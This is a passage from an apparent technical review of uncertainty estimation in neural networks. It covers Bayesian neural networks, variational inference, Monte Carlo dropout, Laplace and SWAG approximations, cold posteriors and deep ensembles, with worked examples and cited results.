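Under logistic regression, by contrast, confidence keeps rising towards 1 as a feature with a non-zero weight moves further beyond the training data. A tree's confidence stays constant there, though ideally an epistemic estimate would become less confident with distance. The tree's accuracy in this region depends on whether the pattern at the edge of the data continues beyond it. Experiments with shifted data have measured how badly tree-based intervals can fail when it does not.

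An input can also lie outside the training data without having an extreme value on any feature. If all the training examples are either young patients with low blood pressure or old patients with high blood pressure, a young patient with high blood pressure is a new kind of case. A tree that splits only on age will group this patient with the young ones, while a tree that splits only on blood pressure will group the patient with the old ones. The trees in a forest containing both kinds would disagree, but if nearly all of them split on age, there would be hardly any disagreement. Checking that each feature lies within its training range would flag the reading of 2,500 but not this patient.

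## Bayesian neural networks: averaging over possible weights

A tree's confidence stays constant outside its training data, and logistic regression's confidence rises towards 1. A Bayesian neural network can avoid both problems by averaging the predictions from many possible settings of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Settings that all fit the training data may give different predictions for an unfamiliar input, which makes the average less confident.

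The method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting w by the probability that this setting gives to the labels in the training data D. Dividing by the total of these products gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The prediction for a new input x is the average of all the settings' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

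p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Suppose a logistic model has one weight, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 before training. The training data consist of one positive example at input 1. The probability of that positive label is 0.50, 0.73 or 0.88 under the three weights, so the weights have posterior probabilities of 0.24, 0.35 and 0.42. For another input at 1, averaging the three predictions according to these posterior probabilities gives a 0.74 probability of a positive label.

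With three possible weights, the denominator p(D), called the evidence, is a sum of three terms. A network with a million weights and only 100 possible values for each would need a sum over 100^1,000,000 settings. Real weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral, which has no closed form. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the methods that avoid computing the evidence into sampling, which draws settings from the posterior, and optimisation, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

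### What averaging does far from the data

Now let the single weight take any value, and suppose its posterior is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1. The most probable weight is 1. At input 10 it gives a logit of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995. Under the posterior, however, the logit has mean 10 and variance 100. A standard shortcut, the probit approximation, estimates the average probability from the logit's mean m and variance v:

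p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

| Input | Most probable weight only | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The average stops rising because about 16% of the posterior lies below zero. Those weights predict the other class, and their predictions also become more confident as the input moves further out. The exact limit is 0.84, so the approximation is slightly low.

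This protection depends on how uncertain the weight remains after training. With a posterior variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the weight is almost certainly positive, and the average at input 10 is 0.9998. A large training set can therefore make a Bayesian model nearly as confident as an ordinary one, even about inputs far from the training data.

### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution q, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible. In the usual version, q gives each weight an independent normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm that trains such a network with ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the loss changes with each weight.

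Measuring the distance from q to the posterior seems to require the posterior itself. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them equals the following quantity plus log p(D), which does not depend on q:

F = KL(q ‖ prior) − average over q of log p(D | w)

Minimising F therefore brings q closer to the posterior without computing the evidence. The first term penalises q for moving away from the prior, and the second rewards weights that explain the labels. With a prior centred on zero, the first term acts partly as weight decay on the means, as *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes.

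Each training step has four parts:

1. For each weight, draw a random number ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Set the weight to w = μ + σε. The algorithm stores a number ρ and computes σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which keeps σ positive.
3. Run the network with these weights and use backpropagation to find g, the slope of −log p(D | w) − log p(w) at each w.
4. Use g and ε to update μ and ρ.

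For bell curves, the slope of F simplifies to g with respect to μ and to gε − 1/σ with respect to σ. The term −1/σ always pushes the distribution wider. The product gε pushes it narrower, on average, where the loss rises steeply on either side of μ. If σ is 0.5 and the draw is ε = 0.8, then g = 3 gives a slope of 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4, so σ shrinks. With g = 1, the slope is −1.2, so σ grows. Weights that the data determine precisely end up with narrow distributions, while those that hardly affect the fit keep distributions close to the prior.

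Training usually processes the data in small batches, but the penalty for departing from the prior must count only once over the whole dataset. It can be split equally among the batches. Blundell and colleagues found that halving it from each batch to the next worked well, so that with three batches the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each training step took about twice as long as with dropout. Each prediction takes one pass through the network per sampled set of weights. In networks with two layers of 1,200 units, the test errors were as follows.

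| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, prior with one bell curve | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, prior mixing a wide and a narrow bell curve | 1.32% |

The choice of prior accounted for the difference between the worst and best results. The best result differed from dropout's by four of the 10,000 test digits. These figures don't measure calibration. The evidence for better uncertainty estimates came from a curve-fitting example, in which the predicted range widened where there were no training points, while an ordinary network gave one arbitrary extrapolation with high confidence.

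Treating the weights as independent ignores the correlations between them. Suppose the posterior gives each of two weights a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, because the data mostly determine their sum. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of only 0.19. The true variance of the sum is 0.2 and that of the difference is 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.38 for both, so predictions that depend on the sum become too uncertain and those that depend on the difference become far too certain. A single bell curve per weight also covers only one peak of a posterior that may have many.

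### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. During training, it randomly switches off some of the network's units for each example, so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. Standard dropout leaves all units on for predictions and scales the weights down to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times, and averages the class probabilities.

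Suppose a logit is the sum of two units' contributions. Each unit adds 4 when it is on and is off half the time. The standard prediction scales each contribution to 2, which gives a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98. The four on-off combinations give logits of 0, 4, 4 and 8, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.98, 0.98 and 1.00. The average probability is 0.87.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave this procedure a Bayesian interpretation. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout defines a distribution q over the weights. They showed that the usual training loss with dropout and weight decay approximates the variational objective F for a deep Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. The result holds for networks of any depth, and it can be applied to networks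 already trained with dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani trained a small image network on MNIST and tested it on twelve pictures of the same digit 1, each rotated further than the last. The network labelled the first five as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s. Over 100 passes, the probability of "5" for a picture in the middle of the sequence varied across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have given a confident 5.

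They also compared dropout with an older form of variational inference and another approximate Bayesian method on ten regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. Dropout had the best average log-likelihood (higher is better) on all ten. On Boston house prices it scored −2.46, against −2.57 and −2.90 for the other two. The same network without dropout scored −2.59, which suggests that dropout accounted for much of the advantage.

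Dropout stores only one set of weights, but the computation needed for a prediction grows with the number of passes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth graphs and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel if the hardware allows. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) surveyed methods for self-driving cars in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*. They considered repeated passes a major obstacle for safety systems with little time and limited hardware, even though dropout needs little memory and no change to the network.

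### Is dropout properly Bayesian?

The best-known objection, which Ian Osband raised in 2016, is that the spread under dropout need not narrow as data accumulate, as a posterior normally should. Under dropout, a weight of size m that stays on with probability p has variance p(1 − p)m². If m is 2 and p is 0.5, the variance is 1 after a hundred examples and still 1 after a million, unless training changes m. The spread then seems to reflect the user's choice of dropout rate more than uncertainty about the weight.

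One reply is to tune the dropout rate, either on validation data or during training, so that it can fall as data accumulate. Another is that the spread of the weights matters less than the spread of the predictions. Training can arrange the weights so that switching units off hardly changes the output where there is plenty of data. Gal and Ghahramani offer some evidence for this. Their networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different levels of uncertainty but ended with almost the same level. However, they compared only two similar rates on a dataset of about 200 points, and the result does not show that uncertainty shrinks at the right speed.

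A more technical objection is that dropout gives a positive probability to a weight of exactly zero, whereas a continuous posterior gives any exact value a probability of zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is therefore infinite and can't be minimised. Replacing each exact value with a very narrow bell curve makes the divergence finite. The width of these curves adds a large constant to the objective, but this doesn't change which weights minimise it.

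That repair justifies calling the training procedure variational inference, but it does not make q a good approximation to the posterior, because optimisation cannot fix a poor choice of q. Whether dropout's uncertainty estimates are useful therefore has to be tested with benchmarks.

### Laplace, SWAG and last-layer methods

Other methods start with a network trained in the ordinary way and add a distribution around its weights. The Laplace approximation uses a bell curve centred on the trained weights, with a width set by the curvature of the loss there. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight closely and its variance is small. For one weight, the variance is one divided by the curvature, so a curvature of 4 gives a variance of 0.25.

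With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair. For a million weights, that is a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify the matrix or apply the method to only part of the network. The last-layer Laplace approximation keeps the earlier layers fixed. If the last layer connects 512 features to ten classes, it has 5,120 weights, and the full matrix has about 26 million entries. Predictions also take little computation, because the network produces the features in one pass and only the last layer needs sampling.

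The drawback is that the method treats those features as certain. If the earlier layers map a strange image to the features of an ordinary dog, uncertainty in the last layer will not reveal the mistake. The last layer can also have very little uncertainty. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, applied the method to networks that classify sleep stages in rodents. Its scores matched those of the single trained network to the reported precision, on both ordinary and shifted data. A likely reason is that the training set of 169 day-long recordings, cut into four-second windows, gives about 3.6 million examples, which would make the last layer's posterior very narrow.

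SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) builds its distribution from the path of training. After the network has been trained, the optimiser continues at a constant learning rate, and the weights move around a region of low loss instead of settling. SWAG records them at intervals and fits a bell curve to the recorded values. If a weight takes the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, its mean is 1.0 and its variance about 0.027. To capture some of the correlations between weights, SWAG averages these separate variances with a second estimate based on the last few recorded sets of weights.

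These movements are only approximately posterior samples. A higher learning rate makes the weights move further, even though the data and the prior stay the same. The path also usually stays in one region, so SWAG misses other weight settings that fit the data equally well.

In the table below, d is the number of weights in the network and R is the number of recent settings that SWAG keeps.

| Method | What it stores | Cost of a prediction | What it loses |
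|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference with independent weights | 2d numbers | One pass per sample | Correlations and other peaks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | d numbers and a dropout rate | One pass per sample | Any shape of posterior that dropout cannot produce |
| Full Laplace | d numbers and a d × d matrix | One pass per sample | Everything beyond the shape of one peak |
| Last-layer Laplace | d numbers and a matrix for the last layer | One pass plus cheap sampling | Uncertainty in all earlier layers |
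| SWAG | About (R + 2)d numbers | One pass per sample | Other regions, and a spread independent of the learning rate |

### Why sharpened posteriors predicted better

All these methods assume that a closer approximation to the posterior would give better predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, challenged that assumption. They sampled from a family of altered posteriors:

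p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) · p(w))^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A lower T gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated around its peaks. The effect is the same as repeating each training example 1/T times and sharpening the prior. Temperature scaling uses a different temperature, which divides the logits of a trained network. In the one-weight example, T = 0.1 reduces the posterior variance from 1 to 0.1 and raises the confidence at input 10 from 0.83 to 0.99.

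If the model and the prior are right, T = 1 should be best on average. Wenzel and colleagues instead found that the ordinary posterior (T = 1) predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way. For a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy and NLL were much better at temperatures below 0.1 and stayed good down to 0.0001. The Brier score and ECE improved too. For a text network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2.

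Earlier researchers had already been sharpening their posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues listed four sampling studies that used temperatures below 1, one of them because of a programming mistake. Several variational studies had reduced the penalty for departing from the prior to between a half and a hundred-thousandth of its proper weight, which has a similar effect. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

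They tested whether poor sampling caused the effect, since their method computed gradients from small batches of data and skipped a step that corrects the resulting errors. The method agreed with a more exact sampler on small networks, using artificial data for which T = 1 was optimal by construction. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on the real data either. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because when they drew image networks at random from it, each one assigned most photographs to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not solve the problem, and the effect was stronger in larger networks.

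### Full sampling

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posterior as accurately as possible, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights like a particle sliding over a landscape where probable settings are valleys. It takes many small steps, each based on the gradient over the whole training set, and then accepts or rejects the final position to correct for errors in those steps.

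On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. Running three chains, with 240 usable samples from each, required as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 specialised chips and presented the method as a research tool, not for practical use. The sampling was still imperfect. Different chains gave similar distributions for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights differed greatly between chains.

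At T = 1, the sampled posterior had better accuracy and log-likelihood than a single network or a deep ensemble of 50 networks on two image datasets and the IMDB reviews. ECE was low for most methods and highest for the single network. The individual samples were often very overconfident. For some test images, some samples gave the true label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Averaging can turn such extreme predictions into reasonable ones, much as a forest does with the predictions of pure leaves.

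Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The copies provide extra evidence, but the usual formula counts each image only once, so a lower temperature may partly correct for this. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

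Augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result, because the text network used none. On that task, Izmailov and colleagues found the best accuracy and log-likelihood at T = 1, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had found a clear benefit from lower temperatures. The two groups used different samplers and different priors, with a variance of 1/40 for Izmailov and colleagues and 1 for Wenzel and colleagues. Either difference could have contributed, although Izmailov and colleagues found their own results fairly insensitive to the prior's variance.

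Later work points to several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect using each of the three factors in its title on its own. Curation means keeping only examples with clear labels. A label that several people had to agree on carries more evidence than the single label the model counts it as. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, where the ordinary posterior fits the data less closely than it should. This is compatible with all three causes, since undercounted evidence and an unsuitable prior can both keep the model from fitting the data closely. A cold posterior is therefore better evidence of a mismatch between the model and the data than of a fault in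 averaging.

### Why a more exact posterior can do worse under shift

The good results of full sampling did not extend to corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10 photographs altered in 16 ways, such as by adding noise, at five strengths. The sampled posterior was the least robust method in the comparison, and at high strengths even a single ordinary network did better. Its uncertainty was still slightly better than a deep ensemble's for detecting images that came from other datasets. For images of house numbers, its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble.

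*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) traces much of the problem to weights that the training data provide no information about. In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black (zero) in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it cannot affect the fit. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, whereas ordinary training with weight decay shrinks it to zero. As long as the pixel stays black, the weight has no effect on predictions under either approach.

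Noise in the test image changes that. Suppose a logistic model has a logit of 3 for a clean image, which gives a confidence of 0.95, and 100 border pixels whose weights still follow a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. If noise raises each of those pixels to 0.5, they add a variance of 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the logit, and the probit approximation gives an average confidence of 0.71. The same model with border weights of zero stays at 0.95. Averaging lowers only the confidence in this simple model, but in a network with several layers, the random weights disturb the hidden units and can also change the predicted label.

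Border pixels are easy to remove, but the same problem occurs whenever inputs have a fixed linear relationship during training. If two measurements are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution and has no effect until a faulty sensor makes the measurements differ. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the two weights toward equality, so the network averages the two readings. Bayesian sampling also includes networks that give one reading a large positive weight and the other a large negative one.

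Some approximations avoid this problem because they are inexact. The data never produce a gradient for a border weight, so in SWAG that weight hardly moves and gets almost no variance. Under dropout, a weight that has decayed to zero stays zero whether its unit is on or off. Last-layer methods don't vary the input weights at all. But variational inference and a full Laplace approximation should return these weights to the prior if done faithfully.

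The exact posterior is correct given the chosen prior, which leaves the effect of a bright border pixel unknown. People know that a little noise at the edge rarely changes which digit is in the picture, but a prior with an independent bell curve for each weight doesn't include that knowledge. A better prior could include it, and Izmailov and colleagues also found that a lower temperature made the sampled networks much more robust to noise.

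### Larger networks and adapters

The computation needed for training long hindered variational inference in large networks. As of early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised industrial use of Bayesian neural networks. IVON, an optimiser that Shen and colleagues presented in 2024, reduces the extra computation by using information that training already produces. The product gε from the training step above, divided by σ and averaged over many draws, estimates the curvature of the loss. IVON keeps a running average of this estimate and uses it to set each weight's variance. Its memory use and speed are close to those of Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, which also keeps running averages for every weight. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train image networks and the language model GPT-2 from scratch, and reported accuracy that matched or exceeded Adam's, with better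 uncertainty estimates.

Variational gradient descent, a less computationally demanding variant, gives every weight the same fixed variance and learns only the means. Sørensen and colleagues describe its objective as the ordinary training loss averaged over random changes to the weights. This favours weights for which small changes increase the loss only slightly, but the variance no longer indicates which weights the data determine well.

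For large language models, researchers have mostly applied Bayesian methods to the small part that changes in fine-tuning. A low-rank adapter keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA fits a Laplace approximation to such adapters after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' BLoB, from 2024, instead learns the means and variances during fine-tuning, as Bayes by Backprop does. Both groups reported better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning, which can make a model very overconfident when the dataset is small.

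Even with an adapter, the curvature matrix needs further simplification, since the full matrix for 65,536 weights would have 4.3 billion entries. The resulting posterior also covers only the weights learned in fine-tuning. The billions of original weights stay fixed, as the features do in a last-layer method, so an error from the original training can carry over into every sampled version of the model.

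## Deep ensembles: averaging separately trained networks

A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks, usually of the same design, each trained separately from its own random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of the networks' class probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Researchers had long combined networks to raise accuracy, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether such ensembles give good uncertainty estimates.

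### The recipe

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as NLL or the Brier score, as the training loss.
2. Give each network different random starting weights. The recommended number of networks is five.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order.
4. Average the networks' class probabilities, with equal weights.

The networks never interact during training, so they can train in parallel. Five networks still take five times the computation and storage of one.

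Unlike bagged trees, the networks in a deep ensemble are all trained on the same data. Bagging suits a learning algorithm that would otherwise return the same model every time. Neural networks trained from different random starts already differ, and bagging would leave out about 37% of the training examples for each one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

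They also proposed an optional addition to the third step, training on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so as to raise the loss. The algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to each input feature and moves every feature a small distance ε in the direction that makes the loss larger:

x′ = x + ε · sign(slope of the loss at x)

They set ε to 1% of each feature's range, so a pixel with values from 0 to 255 changes by 2.55. The network trains on both versions with the same label, which discourages its probabilities from changing sharply near a training example.

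For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's mean is the average of the means, and its variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 5, of which 1 is the average variance and 4 comes from the networks' disagreement.

### What the first experiments found

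Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with the published results of Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression datasets. The ensembles' NLL was lower on eight of them and at most 0.02 higher on the other two. On a dataset about yachts, for example, the NLL was 1.18 for the ensemble and 1.55 for dropout. However, the ensembles' average predictions had a higher root mean squared error than dropout's on eight of the ten datasets, though the difference was often within the margin of error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to training on NLL instead of squared error.

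On MNIST digits and photographs of house numbers, ensembles beat dropout in accuracy, NLL and Brier score when they used as many networks as dropout used passes. Adversarial training improved the results on MNIST at every ensemble size. On house numbers it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. The ImageNet experiment tested only the effect of ensemble size. A single network had an error of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.96, five networks had 19.1% and 0.81, and ten had 18.7% and 0.79, so most of the gain came from the first five.

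Other tests used inputs from classes that were not in the training data. Networks trained on digits had to classify pictures of letters, so the entropy of their predictions should be high. Entropy rose much faster with the number of networks than with the number of dropout passes, and dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

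Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold. A model does well on this test only if it gives letters low confidence. Dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while the ensembles were much more accurate.

### Why the average scores better than its members

Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.20 to the true label. Their NLLs are 0.01, 0.51 and 1.61, with a mean of 0.71. The average probability is 0.597, which has an NLL of 0.52.

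The ensemble's NLL can never exceed the members' mean NLL. The curve of −log p is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve. The mean of the members' NLLs lies on or above the curve at their average probability, and the ensemble's NLL lies on the curve itself. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality:

−log(average of pₘ) ≤ average of (−log pₘ)

The two sides are equal only if all members give the true label the same probability.

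The Brier score is also convex. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that for this score, the gap between the members' mean score and the ensemble's score equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If the three networks choose between two classes, their mean Brier score is 0.533 and the ensemble's is 0.325, and the difference of 0.208 is the summed variance.

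The inequality holds for every input, including shifted ones, and for any set of members, however bad. But it compares the ensemble only with the average member. In the example, the best member has an NLL of 0.01, far lower than the ensemble's, although nobody could know in advance which member would be best.

Accuracy has no such guarantee. For example, when there are two possible labels, three networks might give the true label probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of the networks are right, but the ensemble is wrong because the average is only 0.37. Averaging can also worsen calibration, because well-calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble, as with forests.

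### Why random starts lead to different networks

Averaging helps only if the members make different predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) examines how much the members differ and whether methods that sample around a single trained network can match that diversity.

Fort and colleagues had to compare predictions because networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. They counted how often two networks predicted different labels for the same images. Snapshots from one training run mostly agreed with each other, while networks from different random starts disagreed much more often.

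They then sampled networks around a trained one using four methods: dropout, two kinds of bell curve fitted to weights from the recent training path (much as SWAG does), and steps in random directions. Some samples had weights far from the original network's but still made similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, separately trained networks combined accuracy with disagreement better than samples from any of the four methods. The advantage was larger on harder problems and with more powerful networks.

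Fort and colleagues showed networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the entropy identity to measure how much the networks disagreed.

| Source of the networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Steps in random directions from one network | 0.155 |
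| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Bell curve with some correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Bell curve with independent weights | 0.034 |

The shape of the loss as a function of the weights helps explain these results. The loss has many low regions, and it rises steeply in the middle of a straight line between two separately trained networks. Researchers have found curved paths between such networks along which the loss stays low but the predictions change, so the two networks are different solutions, and a sampler that stays near one misses the other.

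A random seed usually sets both a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Fort and colleagues varied the two separately and found that each increases disagreement between the trained networks, with the starting weights contributing more.

Even so, the members' errors are far from independent. If two networks each classified 90% of images correctly in a ten-class task and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues found that real networks disagree less than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, which leaves room for methods that make the members' predictions differ more.

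### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. But Wilson and Izmailov argued in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that a deep ensemble approximates a Bayesian average over several peaks of the posterior.

A network trained to minimize NLL plus weight decay lies at a peak of the posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the ensemble as an approximate posterior that puts equal probability on each of its networks' peaks. The ensemble's prediction is then an average over settings of the weights, as it is when a Bayesian neural network samples its weights. If networks near one peak nearly always agree, five networks from five peaks represent the posterior's range of predictions better than five from the same peak.

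One objection concerns the members' weights. If models A and B were equally plausible beforehand and the training data are 1,000 times more probable under A, Bayes' rule gives A a weight of 0.999. More data would normally push one model's weight even closer to 1. An ensemble of A and B gives each a weight of one half, however much data there is. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe Bayesian averaging as gradually selecting the single best model, and ensembling as combining models into a more powerful one. They expect combination to work better when none of the available models is exactly right.

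The ensemble's spread can also be wrong. The posterior in the earlier single-weight example had only one peak, so every random start would lead to it. All the members would then be identical, and the ensemble's confidence at input 10 would be 0.99995 instead of the Bayesian average of 0.83. The members' disagreement depends on how many different solutions training finds and leaves out the uncertainty around each one.

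Gillis and Trappenberg likewise say that the method lacks the formal justification of variational inference or sampling, though they describe two attempts to provide one. Wild and colleagues established a more rigorous link between ensembles and variational inference in 2023. Pearce and colleagues had earlier developed anchored ensembles, whose training pulls each member's weights towards a separate random draw from the prior instead of towards zero, as ordinary weight decay does. A weight that has no effect on the training loss then keeps a different value in each member, much as it would vary across samples from the posterior.

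That is closer to Bayes' rule but isn't always an advantage. On MNIST, for example, random weights on the border pixels helped make exact Bayesian networks sensitive to noise. In practice, how well ensembles' estimates perform in tests matters more than whether ensembles count as Bayesian.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Ensembles usually outperform their individual members, but five networks have five times as many weights as one. Abe and colleagues asked whether a single larger network would bring the same benefits, and whether disagreement among members improves uncertainty estimates when the data distribution shifts.

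They began by dividing an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured uncertainty with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. With this measure,

ensemble uncertainty = average member uncertainty + variance among members

If two models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the ensemble's total uncertainty of 0.50 is the sum of the models' average uncertainty, 0.18, and their disagreement, 0.32. If disagreement carried information about unfamiliar data beyond what individual uncertainty provides, members should disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones even when their individual uncertainty is the same.

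Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted images came from newly collected test sets, another collection with the same classes, and artificially corrupted photographs. Ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted images overall. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement differed by at most a few percentage points between ordinary and shifted data. The members disagreed more under shift because each was less certain, which can also be measured with a single network.

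This result also weakens the Bayesian interpretation of ensembles. Abe and colleagues showed in an example that exact Bayesian inference does give higher variance on unfamiliar data after controlling for noise. They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples, though they do not reject the view of ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages. They also advise caution in treating disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty.

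They matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 largely on the same images. The correlation between their per-image gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set.

Finally, Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles lose less performance under shift than their ordinary test results would predict. Among single networks, error on ordinary images closely predicts error on shifted images. If networks with 5% error on ordinary images typically have 15% on shifted ones, an ensemble with 5% on ordinary images is unusually robust only if it has less than 15% on shifted ones. They established the trend with 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, and found that ensembles followed it for error, NLL, Brier score and a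 measure of squared calibration error. Ensembles that mixed different network designs followed it too. They couldn't run the test with ECE because a network's ECE on ordinary images hardly predicted its ECE on shifted ones.

Abe and colleagues note that ensembles are still useful despite these findings. Ensembling reliably improves a given network on both ordinary and shifted data, and a single network that matches the ensemble can be hard to find and train. Guo and colleagues' results with deeper and wider networks also showed that larger networks are not necessarily better calibrated. The choice between an ensemble and a larger single network depends on the available computation and memory.

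The shifted images in these tests all belonged to the training classes. Fort and colleagues tested images of house numbers, which were outside their networks' training classes, and found that separately trained networks disagreed strongly about them. But they did not control for each network's own uncertainty, so neither study settles whether disagreement helps to detect inputs from outside the training classes beyond what a good single network's confidence already reveals.

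### Adding a spread around each member

A deep ensemble puts only one network on each peak of the posterior, so adding a spread around each network with SWAG or the Laplace approximation should improve it. In 2019, Fort and colleagues found complementary gains from such combinations. Jordahn and colleagues tested the idea with larger ensembles and more kinds of data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film-review sentences and a regression task on molecular energy.

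They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and design, then formed ensembles of up to 20. Three variants added a spread around each member, using SWAG, last-layer Laplace, or a more flexible version of last-layer Laplace. A fourth used only the averaged weights at the centre of SWAG's bell curve. They then ranked the plain ensemble and the four variants from 1 (best) to 5 by log-likelihood on ordinary test data. Three of the average ranks were as follows.

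| Number of members | Plain ensemble | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Adding a spread clearly helped a single network. With ten or more networks, the plain ensemble ranked best, although some combinations stayed marginally ahead on the molecule data. The combinations were also still slightly better at detecting inputs from other datasets, but they did worse on ordinary data.

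To find the cause, Jordahn and colleagues drew more samples from each member's distribution, but this did not help because the results had levelled off by 200 samples in total. Weighting the members by validation performance gave almost equal weights. Shrinking the spread around every member in the CIFAR networks improved log-likelihood in nearly every case, so the original spread had been too wide for an ensemble.

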